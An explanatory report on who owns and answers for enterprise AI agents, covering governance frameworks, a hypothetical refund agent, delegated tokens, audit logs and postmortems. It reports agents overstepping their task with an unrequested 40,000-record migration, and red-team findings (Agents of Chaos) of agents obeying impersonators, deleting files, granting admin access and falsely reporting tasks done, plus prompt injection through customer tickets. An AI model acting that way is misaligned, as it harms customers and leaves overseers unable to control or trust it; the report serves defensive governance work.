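*CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating company agents, lists eight groups among which accountability can become unclear, including business owners, model providers, security teams and users. One response is to appoint a single person above them all.

If five people own an agent and an alert arrives at three in the morning, each can reasonably wait for another to act, while a sole owner knows that the decision is hers. She also has to consider the agent's permissions together. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. The paper proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose in that owner's words, no more permissions than the purpose needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. The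 expiry date is probably the best part, because an agent that everyone has forgotten will stop instead of running on with live credentials.

Most of the evidence that shared responsibility gets lost comes from areas other than software agents. Catalyst's *Who should own AI?*, which draws on a survey of 2,891 European leaders, warns that responsibility can become diffuse when organisations call culture or ethics "everyone's responsibility". Catalyst bases its model on how companies govern inclusive culture, so its findings support a sole owner for a software agent only by analogy.

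Emma Wiles, a researcher at Boston University, recommends that companies make accountability explicit. "Every agent is owned by a person", she told HRD in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports an experiment by Wiles and her colleagues in which treating agents as fellow employees shifted accountability away from humans and lowered the quality of review. Ferrazzi and Smith report that people in the experiment caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. This is a good reason to name a human as the owner instead of the agent, but it doesn't show whether one human is better than three.

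One argument for splitting ownership is that companies often divide authority on purpose. Under segregation of duties, no single party may request, make, approve and release the same change. An owner with full control over support, code and customer data could single-handedly approve the kind of migration that a second person should have questioned. The data owner also has a duty to limit access to customer records, and can't hand that duty to someone else just because an agent would be more useful without those limits.

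A lone owner may also take the blame for other people's decisions, especially if the role comes without enough authority. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports experts' warnings that chief information security officers (CISOs) could be blamed for AI incidents they can't prevent. Erwin, the CISO at the cloud company Fastly, wants responsibility and authority to match across all the teams that manage a risk (*CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*, 2026).

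In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked an expert panel to assess a related claim: "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that of 29 experts, 72% agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company Instalily.ai, called the autonomous decision maker "a governance fiction" that helps companies deflect blame. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with the claim, arguing that such governance doesn't necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not treat agents as autonomous decision makers when the stakes are high, but thought doing so might be fine in other cases.

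The vote shows that most of these experts don't want an agent to be answerable, but it doesn't show which human should be. The organisers recommend "Name a human accountable for every decision" and also "Govern the system, not the agent", meaning that responsibility should extend to the developers, the deployer and the people who set the agent's scope. SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two, and expects companies to name someone and neglect the rest because naming someone is easier. That seems likely. "Every decision" is also too small a unit for an agent that may take hundreds of steps in a run. Nobody can meaningfully answer for each step, but one person can answer for the limits within which the agent acts.

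A company can have most of the benefits of both arrangements if it treats starting an agent differently from stopping it. One person should have to approve the agent's purpose and its permissions as a whole, and explain them afterwards. But every system owner should be able to refuse or withdraw access, and the on-call engineer should be able to halt the agent without asking permission. An unnecessary halt usually does less harm than an unnecessary migration, though a migration that stops halfway can leave a database in a worse state than one that finishes.

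### What the frameworks require

Singapore's framework is the most detailed on agents. IMDA launched it on 22 January 2026 and published version 1.5 in May. Compliance is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA recommends dividing responsibilities among four groups. Senior decision makers set the permitted uses and the limits on data access, product teams build and monitor the agents, cybersecurity teams set baseline protections, and users follow the rules and report problems. This division is only illustrative, but it omits the owners of the systems an agent touches, who matter most when an agent crosses from one team's system to another's.

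IMDA advises that every agent have an identity that leads back to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, so it doesn't insist on a named individual. It can be unclear who in a department should handle a complaint. A supervising agent can't answer for anything, so if the identity leads to one, the company has to follow the chain until it reaches a person. For the refund bug, IMDA's more useful advice is its rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. The support engineer presumably had no right to overwrite 40,000 customer records, so if the retailer had applied the rule, the agent couldn't have done so on the engineer's behalf.

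ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and auditors can certify companies against it. Top management must assign responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles and tell people what they are. Its controls also cover how responsibilities are divided among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers. The standard doesn't prescribe one owner for each agent, so a company could assign every role on paper, pass an audit, and still have an agent whose combined permissions no one had considered.

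The US agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to *Agents of Chaos*, its priority areas are agent identity, authorisation and security. Standards in these areas would make an owner's job easier, because an owner can't limit an agent without being able to tell it apart from other users. Each company would still have to decide who the owner is.

Australia's government has gone further with its own agencies. Version 2 of its policy for the responsible use of AI in government, which took effect in December 2025, requires agencies to name an accountable owner for each AI use within the policy's scope and to keep a register of those uses. Assigning owners to uses rather than to software suits a general-purpose agent, because an agency can have one owner for its use in handling complaints and another for its use in checking invoices. But if both uses depend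 on one credential, neither owner can withdraw it without interrupting the other's work, so the agency still has to decide who controls the credential.

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has the longest record of holding named individuals responsible. It isn't specific to AI, and it applies to financial firms, starting with banks in 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can act against the manager if they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

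The failure at TSB, a British bank, resembled the refund bug on a much larger scale. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' data to a new system, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its outsourcing properly. Because his responsibility was already defined, the regulator could judge how he had handled it and didn't have to look for a culprit afterwards. But naming a manager did not prevent the failure, and his fine came five years after it.

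It is less clear whether the regime has changed conduct in general. When the PRA evaluated it in 2020, the great majority of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that. Banks also changed in many other ways after the financial crisis, and there was no comparable group of British banks outside the regime. Naming individuals gives a regulator somebody to question and punish. It may well also make managers more careful, but the evidence for that is mostly what firms say about themselves.

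McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* divides workflows into three types: those that people lead with help from agents, those that agents lead with people making critical decisions, and those that agents run independently. For the first type, McKinsey proposes two lines of accountability. The person or team using the agent answers for its output, and whoever builds, trains or tunes it answers for its accuracy and guardrails. McKinsey expects these lines to merge in the other two types. A central technology function may also manage the supply of agents.

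The distinction between using and building is sensible, but the proposal is least specific about the riskiest agents. If the two lines merge, somebody has to decide whether the user or the builder is responsible for the agent. McKinsey's examples don't help with that decision because they cover faster product launches and higher sales, not whether anyone answered for a failure. The refund agent also doesn't stay within one type. The engineer probably thought of it as an assistant, but it carried out the migration alone.

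According to a case study in IMDA's framework, MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, instead sorts its agents into five levels based on factors such as what an agent may do and which data it can see. It reserves the heaviest reviews for the highest levels. The retailer could have placed its agent on such a scale before anyone used it, because the agent's write access to production was set in its configuration.

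### Who owns agents in practice

Most figures on ownership come from companies that sell a remedy. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, sponsored by Aembit, which sells software for controlling agents' access. Asked who decides how agents log in and what they can reach, 28% of respondents named security, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT, and 9% a specialist identity and access team. Another 9% said there was no clear owner.

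Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Most respondents could name a team, but they named different ones, so the survey doesn't support the article's answer to its headline question, "At most companies, nobody knows". The survey also asked about access rather than ownership of the agent itself. A company whose security team controls credentials may have nobody who decides what an agent is for, or it may have an excellent owner in another department whom the survey would miss.

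A second, bleaker survey, announced in April by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their environments. *Who Can Say No?* cites what appears to be the same survey, describes it as vendor-funded and rough, and adds that only one in five organisations had a process for retiring agents. An agent the security department doesn't know about may still have an attentive owner elsewhere, so the 82% figure measures visibility better than ownership. But a company can't check whether an agent has an owner if it doesn't know the agent exists.

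Surveys of executives cover AI as a whole more than single agents. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 514 CISOs by the security research firm IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search. Between 15% and 19%, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. A committee might hold the job at those companies, although Hinton concludes that nobody does. At companies with revenue below $1 billion, the CISO most often held the job, at 26%. At those between $1 billion and $10 billion, it was the chief information officer, at 38%. Above $10 billion, it was a chief AI officer or head of AI, at 22%, compared with 18% for the chief information officer. Only 73 CISOs answered for the largest companies, so that lead is about three people.

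Funding and authority seem to lag behind the use of agents. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives responsible for some part of their organisation's AI work, and 48% said that agents act across workflows, but few of these leaders controlled the investment decisions. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a survey by Arkose Labs, a security vendor, in which 300 enterprise leaders reported that an average of 6% of security budgets went to the risk from agents. That share seems low given that 97% expected a serious incident involving an agent within a year, though the right share depends on what else those budgets have to cover.

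The consultancy EY, working with Oxford Economics, surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports that 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, while 6% had what EY considers full control. EY's demanding standard covers monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents, so a company with good controls on its three riskiest agents and none on the rest could fall short.

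Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, but their interviews help explain the numbers. Nearly all the practitioners wanted an inventory of agents and their owners before anything more elaborate. They also feared agents that set themselves new tasks indefinitely with no clear human owner to stop them, though ten interviews are too few to show how common such agents are.

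Some companies have begun to list AI agents on their organisation charts. MIT IDE reports that in a survey of 1,261 HR and finance managers by Wiles and her colleagues, 23% said their company does this. BNY, an American bank, has "digital employees" but says that accountability always remains with its people. That is the right principle, but a company could state it without having decided which person is accountable.

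### A responsibility chart for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer names its head of support operations as the agent's owner and draws up a RACI chart. The chart gives each decision one accountable person. The people consulted give advice before the decision, and the people informed are only told about it.

| Decision | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support manager | Head of support operations | Owners of refunds and payments | Support engineers |
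| Permissions as a whole | Platform team | Head of support operations | Security; owners of ticketing, code and data | Support engineers |
| Access to customer records | Database administrator | Data owner for customer records | Head of support operations; security | Platform team |
| Release of code and migrations | Payments developer who did not request the change | Service owner for payments | Data owner, for any migration | On-call engineer; head of support operations |
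| Monitoring | Platform team | Head of support operations | Security; system owners | On-call engineer |
| Shutdown | On-call engineer | Head of support operations | Nobody beforehand | System owners; vendor |

The head of support operations isn't accountable in every row because, if she also controlled data access and releases, she could approve a change her own department had requested. She still answers for the decision to use an agent that depends on those approvals, and for the combination of permissions it ends up with. The vendor is listed only as a party to inform, because its duties belong in a contract. The agent does much of the work but isn't listed, because the retailer needs to know which person must make sure the work is done properly.

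If this chart had been in force, the refund bug would probably have led only to a delayed repair. The data owner would have had to agree before the agent could write to customer records, and might well have offered a copy to work on instead. A payments developer would have seen the migration before it ran and consulted the data owner about it.

Many companies would find the approval step in that release row too slow. In an August survey, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already let some production changes go ahead on automated test results alone, or were preparing to within a year. The figure had been 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). A drop that large in a month may be partly due to differences in who responded. If the retailer chose automated release, the service owner for payments would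 have to approve the tests instead of each change, and would be accountable for a migration that passed them but destroyed data.

The shutdown row has a more serious problem. Suppose the migration has started, and the on-call engineer wakes the head of support operations, who orders the agent off. The platform team ends the run, but the database keeps executing the script the agent already sent, and the agent's credential still works. Only the database team, which issued the credential, can revoke it, and its administrator is asleep. The chart makes the head of support operations accountable for a shutdown she can't complete, which is the nominal responsibility that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

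This situation is plausible. In Baron's survey, 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and 35% were moderately confident. The rest were only slightly confident, not confident or unsure. A practitioner whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" According to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents*, 49% disable the agent's identity or revoke its tokens, 42% shut down the computing environment it runs in, and 33% remove or change access policies in real time. These methods differ in how much they stop. At the retailer, shutting down the agent's environment would have kept it from sending further commands but left the migration running.

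In *Who Owns the Agent When It Acts on Your Data?*, Garg (2026), an executive at the consultancy Deloitte, recommends a single action that revokes an agent's access to every connected system, and asks whether a company could shut an agent down within 60 seconds. Such an action would give the head of support operations the power her title implies. But database teams have good reason to resist it. If the agent shares an account with other programs, revoking that account could also stop payments, and someone in support might not know this.

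The retailer could settle the matter before it connects the agent. The database team would give the agent its own credential and agree that the head of support operations, or whoever is on call for her, may suspend it at any time without touching anything else. The database team would also plan how to halt a migration safely, and both sides would have to agree before the agent got its access back. They should test the suspension on a working day, since people often don't discover that a shutoff fails until they need it. If the database team refuses these terms, the head of support operations should not connect the agent to the database.

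She could also ask for an agent with access to fewer systems. By default, MSD confines the agents inside its vendors' products to those products. An agent confined to the retailer's ticketing system could have diagnosed the refund bug and drafted a repair for the payments team. The retailer would have lost some of the speed it was paying for, but its head of support operations could have stopped any action the agent was able to take.

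## How can each action be traced to a responsible person?

The head of support operations can answer for the agent only if she can find out what it did. The retailer's ticketing system, code repository and database each keep a log of account names, but a name may not show whether a person or an agent was using the account. How much anyone can work out depends largely on how the company gave the agent its access.

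### Four ways to give an agent access

A person can lend the agent *their own credentials*. This often happens without anyone deciding on it, because an agent on the support engineer's laptop may be able to use whatever the engineer's account can reach. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes the practice as common and warns that it lets the agent impersonate the user. The engineer then appears to have done everything the agent did. An engineer who did something reckless could also blame the agent.

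A *shared service account* belongs to no particular person and is used by several programs, which usually present the same key, a string of characters that a system accepts as proof of permission. NIST points out that a key doesn't prove who is using it, and that companies often leave keys unprotected in files and logs. The PocketOS agent found a key in roughly this way. If the retailer's agent shared an account with a nightly billing program, the database log wouldn't show which program had run the migration.

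An *agent identity* is an account or credential that belongs to the agent alone. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, favours this arrangement. According to TechInformed, developers should give every agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The log would then record the agent's actions under its own name, but that name would not identify the support engineer who started the run.

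A *delegated token* identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. A token is a small piece of signed data that a program presents to a system instead of a password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues set out the method in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard from 2020. They distinguish delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and openly represents the engineer, from impersonation, in which the agent can't be told apart from the engineer.

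At the retailer, it would work like this:

1. The engineer logs in, which produces a token that identifies the engineer.
2. The agent sends that token to the company's authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, along with a second token that identifies the agent.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this engineer.
4. If so, the server issues a new token for the system the agent wants to use.

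The important parts of the new token would look something like this:

```
{
  "sub":   "support.engineer@retailer.example",
  "act":   { "sub": "support-agent@retailer.example" },
  "aud":   "customer-database",
  "scope": "records:write"
}
```

The first line identifies the person, called the subject. The second, the actor claim, identifies the agent. The last two specify the system that should accept the token and what the agent may do there. If the agent sends only the engineer's token in step 2, the result is impersonation instead of delegation, so the retailer should set its server to refuse such requests.

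Under the standard, a program that requests one token for several systems is asking for every listed permission at every one of them. An agent that needed to read tickets, write code and read customer records could end up able to write to all three systems, so it should request a separate token for each. The new token also isn't tightly linked to the one it came from, so cancelling the engineer's login doesn't necessarily cancel a token the agent already holds. This is another way a shutdown can fail. Giving tokens short lifetimes reduces this problem, and one of the standard's examples expires after a minute.

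### The refund bug in two logs

Suppose, for the sake of comparison, that the engineer's account did have the right to change customer records. If the agent had used the engineer's own credentials, the three systems might have recorded this:

```
14:02:11  ticketing  user=support.engineer  read ticket 8841
14:06:40  code       user=support.engineer  change refund code
14:09:03  database   user=support.engineer  run migration, 40000 records
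```

With delegated tokens, and systems that record both names, the same run would look like this:

```
14:02:11  ticketing  subject=support.engineer  actor=support-agent  read ticket 8841
14:06:40  code       subject=support.engineer  actor=support-agent  change refund code
14:09:03  database   subject=support.engineer  actor=support-agent  run migration, 40000 records
```

| Question | Engineer's own credentials | Delegated token |
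|---|---|---|
| Did a person or the agent run the migration? | Unknown | The agent |
| Whom was the agent acting for? | Unknown, as no agent appears | The support engineer |
| Who owns the agent? | Unknown | A register can show this |
| Did the engineer ask for a migration? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did anyone approve it? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Why did the agent choose a migration? | Unknown | Unknown |

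The first log would wrongly suggest that the engineer overwrote 40,000 records by hand. The second is fairer, but it still names only one person, who never mentioned the database. A manager in a hurry could easily take "subject" to mean the person at fault. The head of support operations, who accepted the agent's permissions, isn't named.

The retailer could answer two of the remaining questions by adding a run number that leads to the engineer's original instruction and an approval number that leads to whoever approved the change. It would be harder to establish why the agent chose a migration. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company could make agents keep tamper-proof logs of their intent as well as their actions, but they don't yet have an answer. Tamper-proofing would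 show that nobody had altered the agent's explanation, but the explanation might have been wrong when the agent wrote it. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents several times reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not.

Recording the context of the decision is probably more useful, such as the instruction, the text the agent read and the commands it sent. The NIST project also plans to track where prompts and data came from. If the word "migration" appeared in the ticket but not in the engineer's request, a reviewer would have a good idea of where to look next, even without knowing what happened inside the model.

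A record this full will contain private data. Refund tickets include customers' names, addresses and complaints, and a log that copies them is another place they could leak from. The token may be sensitive too, so Jones and colleagues require companies to encrypt tokens in transit and advise them to include as little data as possible, in some cases replacing the user's name with a pseudonym. The retailer could log the ticket's number instead of its text, and let only a few people match pseudonyms to employees. But if the retailer later deletes the ticket, nobody will be able to see what the agent read.

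### Whose instructions the agent followed

A delegated token shows on whose authority an agent acted, but someone else may have prompted the action. *Agents of Chaos* illustrates this problem with a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory environment. Many of them tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Each had an owner who controlled its set-up and permissions, but other people could also reach it by chat or email.

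The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, unless a request was obviously suspicious. One agent gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. In another test, a researcher adopted the owner's display name. In a channel where the researcher had already made the agent suspicious, it noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match the owner's. But in a new private channel, it accepted the false name, deleted its own files and gave the researcher administrative access.

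The researchers attribute this partly to the agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", an explicit representation of whom an agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes to each. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most urgently, recently or forcefully. The study doesn't estimate how often this happens. The researchers were looking for failures, and one example was enough to show that a failure was possible. Some of their attempts to cause them didn't work, and they had given the agents few restrictions.

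Still, strangers can influence the retailer's agent, because customers write the tickets. If a sentence in a customer's message led the agent to rewrite the database, the delegated token would identify the support engineer as the subject, and every log entry would be accurate. The same problem arises if an attacker takes control of the agent. TechInformed notes that the agent's actions would still run under its trusted identity, so the logs might look legitimate and delay detection.

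The retailer can at least prevent people from gaining access by claiming to be someone else in a conversation. The authorisation server should use a login to identify who is making a request, and no text in a ticket or chat should be able to change that identification. An agent might still accept a customer's claim to be the head of payments, but it couldn't get a token with the head of payments' rights.

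*Agents of Chaos* concludes that responsibility in such systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs. That seems too pessimistic for a company that controls its own logins, because it can establish who started a run and who granted the access. But logs can't establish whether those people deserve blame for what a stranger persuaded the agent to do.

### When one agent calls another

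The chain between person and action gets longer if the support agent hands the migration to a separate database agent. RFC 8693 allows for this by placing one actor claim inside another. The outer claim identifies the database agent as the current actor, and the inner claim identifies the support agent as the previous one. Earlier actors are included only as history, so a system that receives the token must ignore them when it decides whether to grant access.

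Engineers are still working out how to make that history reliable. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says existing standards provide no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, or to classify actors by type. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, say the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain through several exchanges. They propose six versions, some of which disclose only part of the chain, because a company may not want to reveal to every system who was involved. Both documents are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals rather than agreed standards.

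NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) hopes to show how such standards fit together. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to identify agents, link them to the people they act for, limit their access and log what they do. It suggested software development and deployment as one use case, which would cover much of the refund bug. The project would initially leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In November, however, the demonstration was still being planned. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarized the comments and invited more, but had no practice guide for companies to follow.

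The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, has a community group on identity management for AI. In March the group's threat-modelling subgroup submitted the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) to a separate NIST inquiry into agent security. The foundation's AuthZEN specification gives systems a standard way to check with a separate policy service whether to allow an action. The retailer's database could use it to check whether this agent, acting for this engineer, may run a migration on customer records. The data owner could then change the rule in one place without modifying the agent.

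The retailer doesn't have to wait for this to finish. NIST says companies can already issue short-lived tokens that work only for a particular system and purpose. The unsolved problems mostly concern long chains and agents that cross from one company to another.

### Keeping the owner's name current

The retailer can use the token to find the engineer who started the run. To find the agent's owner, it needs to keep an up-to-date register.

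Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a system for managing agents' accounts, has such a register, but Microsoft uses "owner" more narrowly, to mean a technical administrator who configures the agent and manages its credentials. A "sponsor" is the business representative accountable for the agent's purpose and for whether the company should keep it. Every agent identity needs at least one sponsor, but owners are optional. At the retailer, the head of support operations would be the sponsor, and somebody on the platform team would be the owner in Microsoft's sense.

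A sponsor can disable an agent but can't change its settings. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reported in September that a sponsor can't switch the agent back on either; only an owner or administrator can. This is sensible because the head of support operations can stop the agent at once but needs a technical colleague's agreement to restart it. Her authority is still incomplete, because she also needs that colleague to narrow the agent's permissions.

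The rule that every agent must have a sponsor ensures that the sponsor field is filled, but the sponsor may be a whole department or whoever happened to set the agent up. Microsoft allows an agent to have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's powers. If a user creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, that user usually becomes the sponsor automatically.

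If the head of support operations resigned, sponsorship of the agent would pass automatically to her manager. In one guide, Microsoft presents this as "ensuring there is always a human accountable". But Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says the transfer happens silently unless the customer sets up notifications. The agent keeps running with the same permissions, but its new sponsor may not know it exists and so may be unable to explain its conduct.

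According to another Microsoft guide, customers can add steps that email the manager and any other sponsors when somebody moves or leaves. This helps a lot, but people miss emails. The retailer could go further and suspend the agent's write access unless the new sponsor accepts the role within, say, two weeks. The expiry date that *Who Can Say No?* proposes would have a similar effect. Either rule would sometimes interrupt useful work because a manager was on holiday, but that seems better than having an unsupervised agent in the customer database.

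A register also has to cover agents that nobody thought to list. The guidance from the six security agencies recommends that operators keep a trusted registry and deny access to any agent or key missing from it, according to TechInformed. An unlisted agent then can't connect, which gives whoever built it a reason to register it. This check misses an agent that uses an employee's own credentials, because it looks the same as the employee to the system. The register therefore depends on how well the company enforces its ban on lending credentials.

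Registration could also work between companies. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that agents should be registered to identified legal persons, meaning people or organisations that can own property and be sued, and that organisations should admit only registered agents. They argue that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it. If a supplier's agent placed false orders with the retailer, the retailer could at least look up whom to pursue in an independent registry.

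The proposal would be expensive, since somebody would have to run the registry, check the entries and decide what to do about companies or countries that did not join. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question. The registry also would not have prevented the refund bug, because the retailer's agent would have been properly registered to the retailer.

### Separating the request from the approval

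Segregation of duties is meant to stop a bad change before anyone has to trace it. If the person who requests a change can't also approve it, a mistake has to get past two people, and a fraud requires two people to collude. Companies usually enforce the rule by having the release system check that the account approving a change is different from the account that wrote it.

A cross-system agent can defeat that check without breaking into anything. Suppose the retailer's agent has one account for tickets, another for code and a third for releases. The release system lets a change through because the code and the approval came from different accounts, even though the same agent wrote and approved the code in a single run at one engineer's request. Enterprise Security Tech describes a worse case from the agencies' guidance, in which a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments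 or modifies contracts while its audit log entries look legitimate.

Delegated tokens show the overlap because they name the same engineer and agent at every step. The retailer could then configure the release system to refuse any approval from either of them. The check gets harder if the support agent passes the work to a separate release agent, because under the standard, systems are supposed to ignore earlier actors when granting access. The release system would have to use the code repository to identify who wrote the change.

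A safer arrangement gives the agent no power to release anything. The agent could write the migration script, test it on a copy of the data and submit it with the ticket number. A payments developer would then review it, as in the responsibility chart, and the release system would record the approval and tie it to that exact version of the script. If the agent edited the script afterwards, the new version would need its own approval. Amazon introduced a similar check by a second person after the Cost Explorer disruption, when it made peer review mandatory for production access.

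A second agent could review changes faster than a person and might catch errors that a tired developer would miss, but two agents can share a weakness. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents rejected a message from someone impersonating their owner, and each took the other's agreement as reassurance. They were right to reject it, but their check was flawed. The message claimed that an impostor had taken over an account, and both agents checked the claim by asking that same account. If the claim had been true, the impostor would have fooled them both. An agent can usefully review a change first, but the final approval should come from a person who doesn't report to the agent's owner.

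People stop reading approval requests if they get too many of them. NIST calls this "consent fatigue" and compares it to an attack in which someone is sent login prompts until they accept one just to make them stop. An agent that asks permission for every step can train its operator to click "allow" in the same way. The log will then show a named person approving each action, even though nobody thought about any of them. In one respect this is worse than having no approval, because the person who clicked is easy to blame.

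One remedy NIST mentions is the "flight plan", in which a person approves the agent's intended actions as a whole. This works only if something other than the agent's good behaviour keeps it to the plan. The support engineer would probably have approved a plan to read the ticket and change the refund code, and the agent could still have decided halfway through that it needed a migration. The token for that run should therefore not allow migrations. The agent could then read tickets and draft code without asking for approval, and the payments developer would get only the migration request, which they would have good reason to read because 40,000 customer records were at stake.

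## How should an agent incident be investigated?

The retailer's logs can show that its agent ran a migration for the support engineer, but not why a support tool could write to customer records or why the people who set it up thought that was safe. Someone has to ask those people, and they have to be willing to give answers that make them look careless. Software companies often use a blameless postmortem for this, a written review that looks for the conditions behind a failure without punishing people for honest mistakes.

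### How a postmortem works

The process starts with a *trigger*, a rule the company sets in advance. It might require a review after any loss of customer data, any outage longer than an hour, or any action an agent takes outside its task. If managers decide case by case, they will be tempted to skip the incidents that embarrass them.

Next, the people involved put together a timeline of what the systems logged and what each person saw, did and expected at the time. Expectations matter because a decision that looks foolish afterwards usually made sense to the person who made it. For example, an engineer may have ignored an alert because forty others that week were false.

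The reviewers then look for *contributing conditions*. Serious failures tend to need several things to go wrong together, although engineers often talk about "the root cause". The deletion of Grigorev's course platform had several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented it.

Each condition worth fixing gets an *action* with one named owner and a date. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's workbook for reliability engineers, adds that an action needs a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can check. For example, an action could be to add an alert that fires when a set share of machines disappears, rather than to "improve monitoring", which is too vague to check. Google also favors changing systems over trying to change people, and gives making humans less error-prone as an example of a bad action.

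The last step is *follow-up*, when somebody checks that the owners finished their actions and that the fixes work. Google warns that if a company rewards engineers for writing postmortems but not for completing the actions, many of those actions will go unfinished.

The chapter's example resembles the refund bug, though it involves ordinary automation. Google was retiring one rack of servers when a step failed, so engineers ran the process again. By then the list of machines to erase was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as meaning every machine. Within minutes it had erased the disks of all servers of that type around the world. Google presents a bad postmortem of this failure, which blames one engineer alone and has four owners, and then a good one, which a team circulated in under a week. The good one blames nobody and proposes limiting how many servers a single operation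 can affect.

Three years later a similar failure did much less damage. Google credits those actions, but this is a single case with no comparison. Google's broader claim that blameless reviews make systems more reliable also rests on its own experience, so better evidence has to come from outside Google.

### From cockpits to software

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington and all 92 people aboard died. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly on the approach. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning on to TWA.

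The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. Under this Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA removes the names from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

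Safety researchers call this kind of bargain a just culture. The psychologist James Reason used the term in the 1990s for an organisation that encourages people to report errors but is clear about what it won't tolerate. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker pointed out in *Just Culture* (2007) that most people agree recklessness deserves punishment, but no obvious line separates it from honest error, so a lot depends on who draws the line. A manager at the retailer who had approved the agent's access would have an interest in calling the support engineer reckless.

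John Allspaw took Dekker's ideas to web companies. In 2012, when he ran technical operations at Etsy, an online marketplace, he described how its engineers could explain what they had done, seen and assumed without fear of punishment. He argued that an engineer who expects punishment leaves out the details that would explain the failure, and then the company repeats it. Google's reliability engineers published their first chapter on the subject in 2016, and many software companies now have some version of the practice.

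### Does protection bring out more reports?

Danish air traffic controllers used to risk penalties if they reported their own errors, and journalists could ask to see the reports. In 2001 the Danish parliament made these reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. As in the US, the protection did not cover accidents or sabotage. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

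The rise is too large to be due to chance, but protection wasn't the only change. The law also made it an offence not to report, so some controllers may have reported for fear of punishment. Many of the new reports were probably about small matters that nobody had previously thought worth writing up. The Danish figures are therefore better evidence for the law as a whole than for protection alone.

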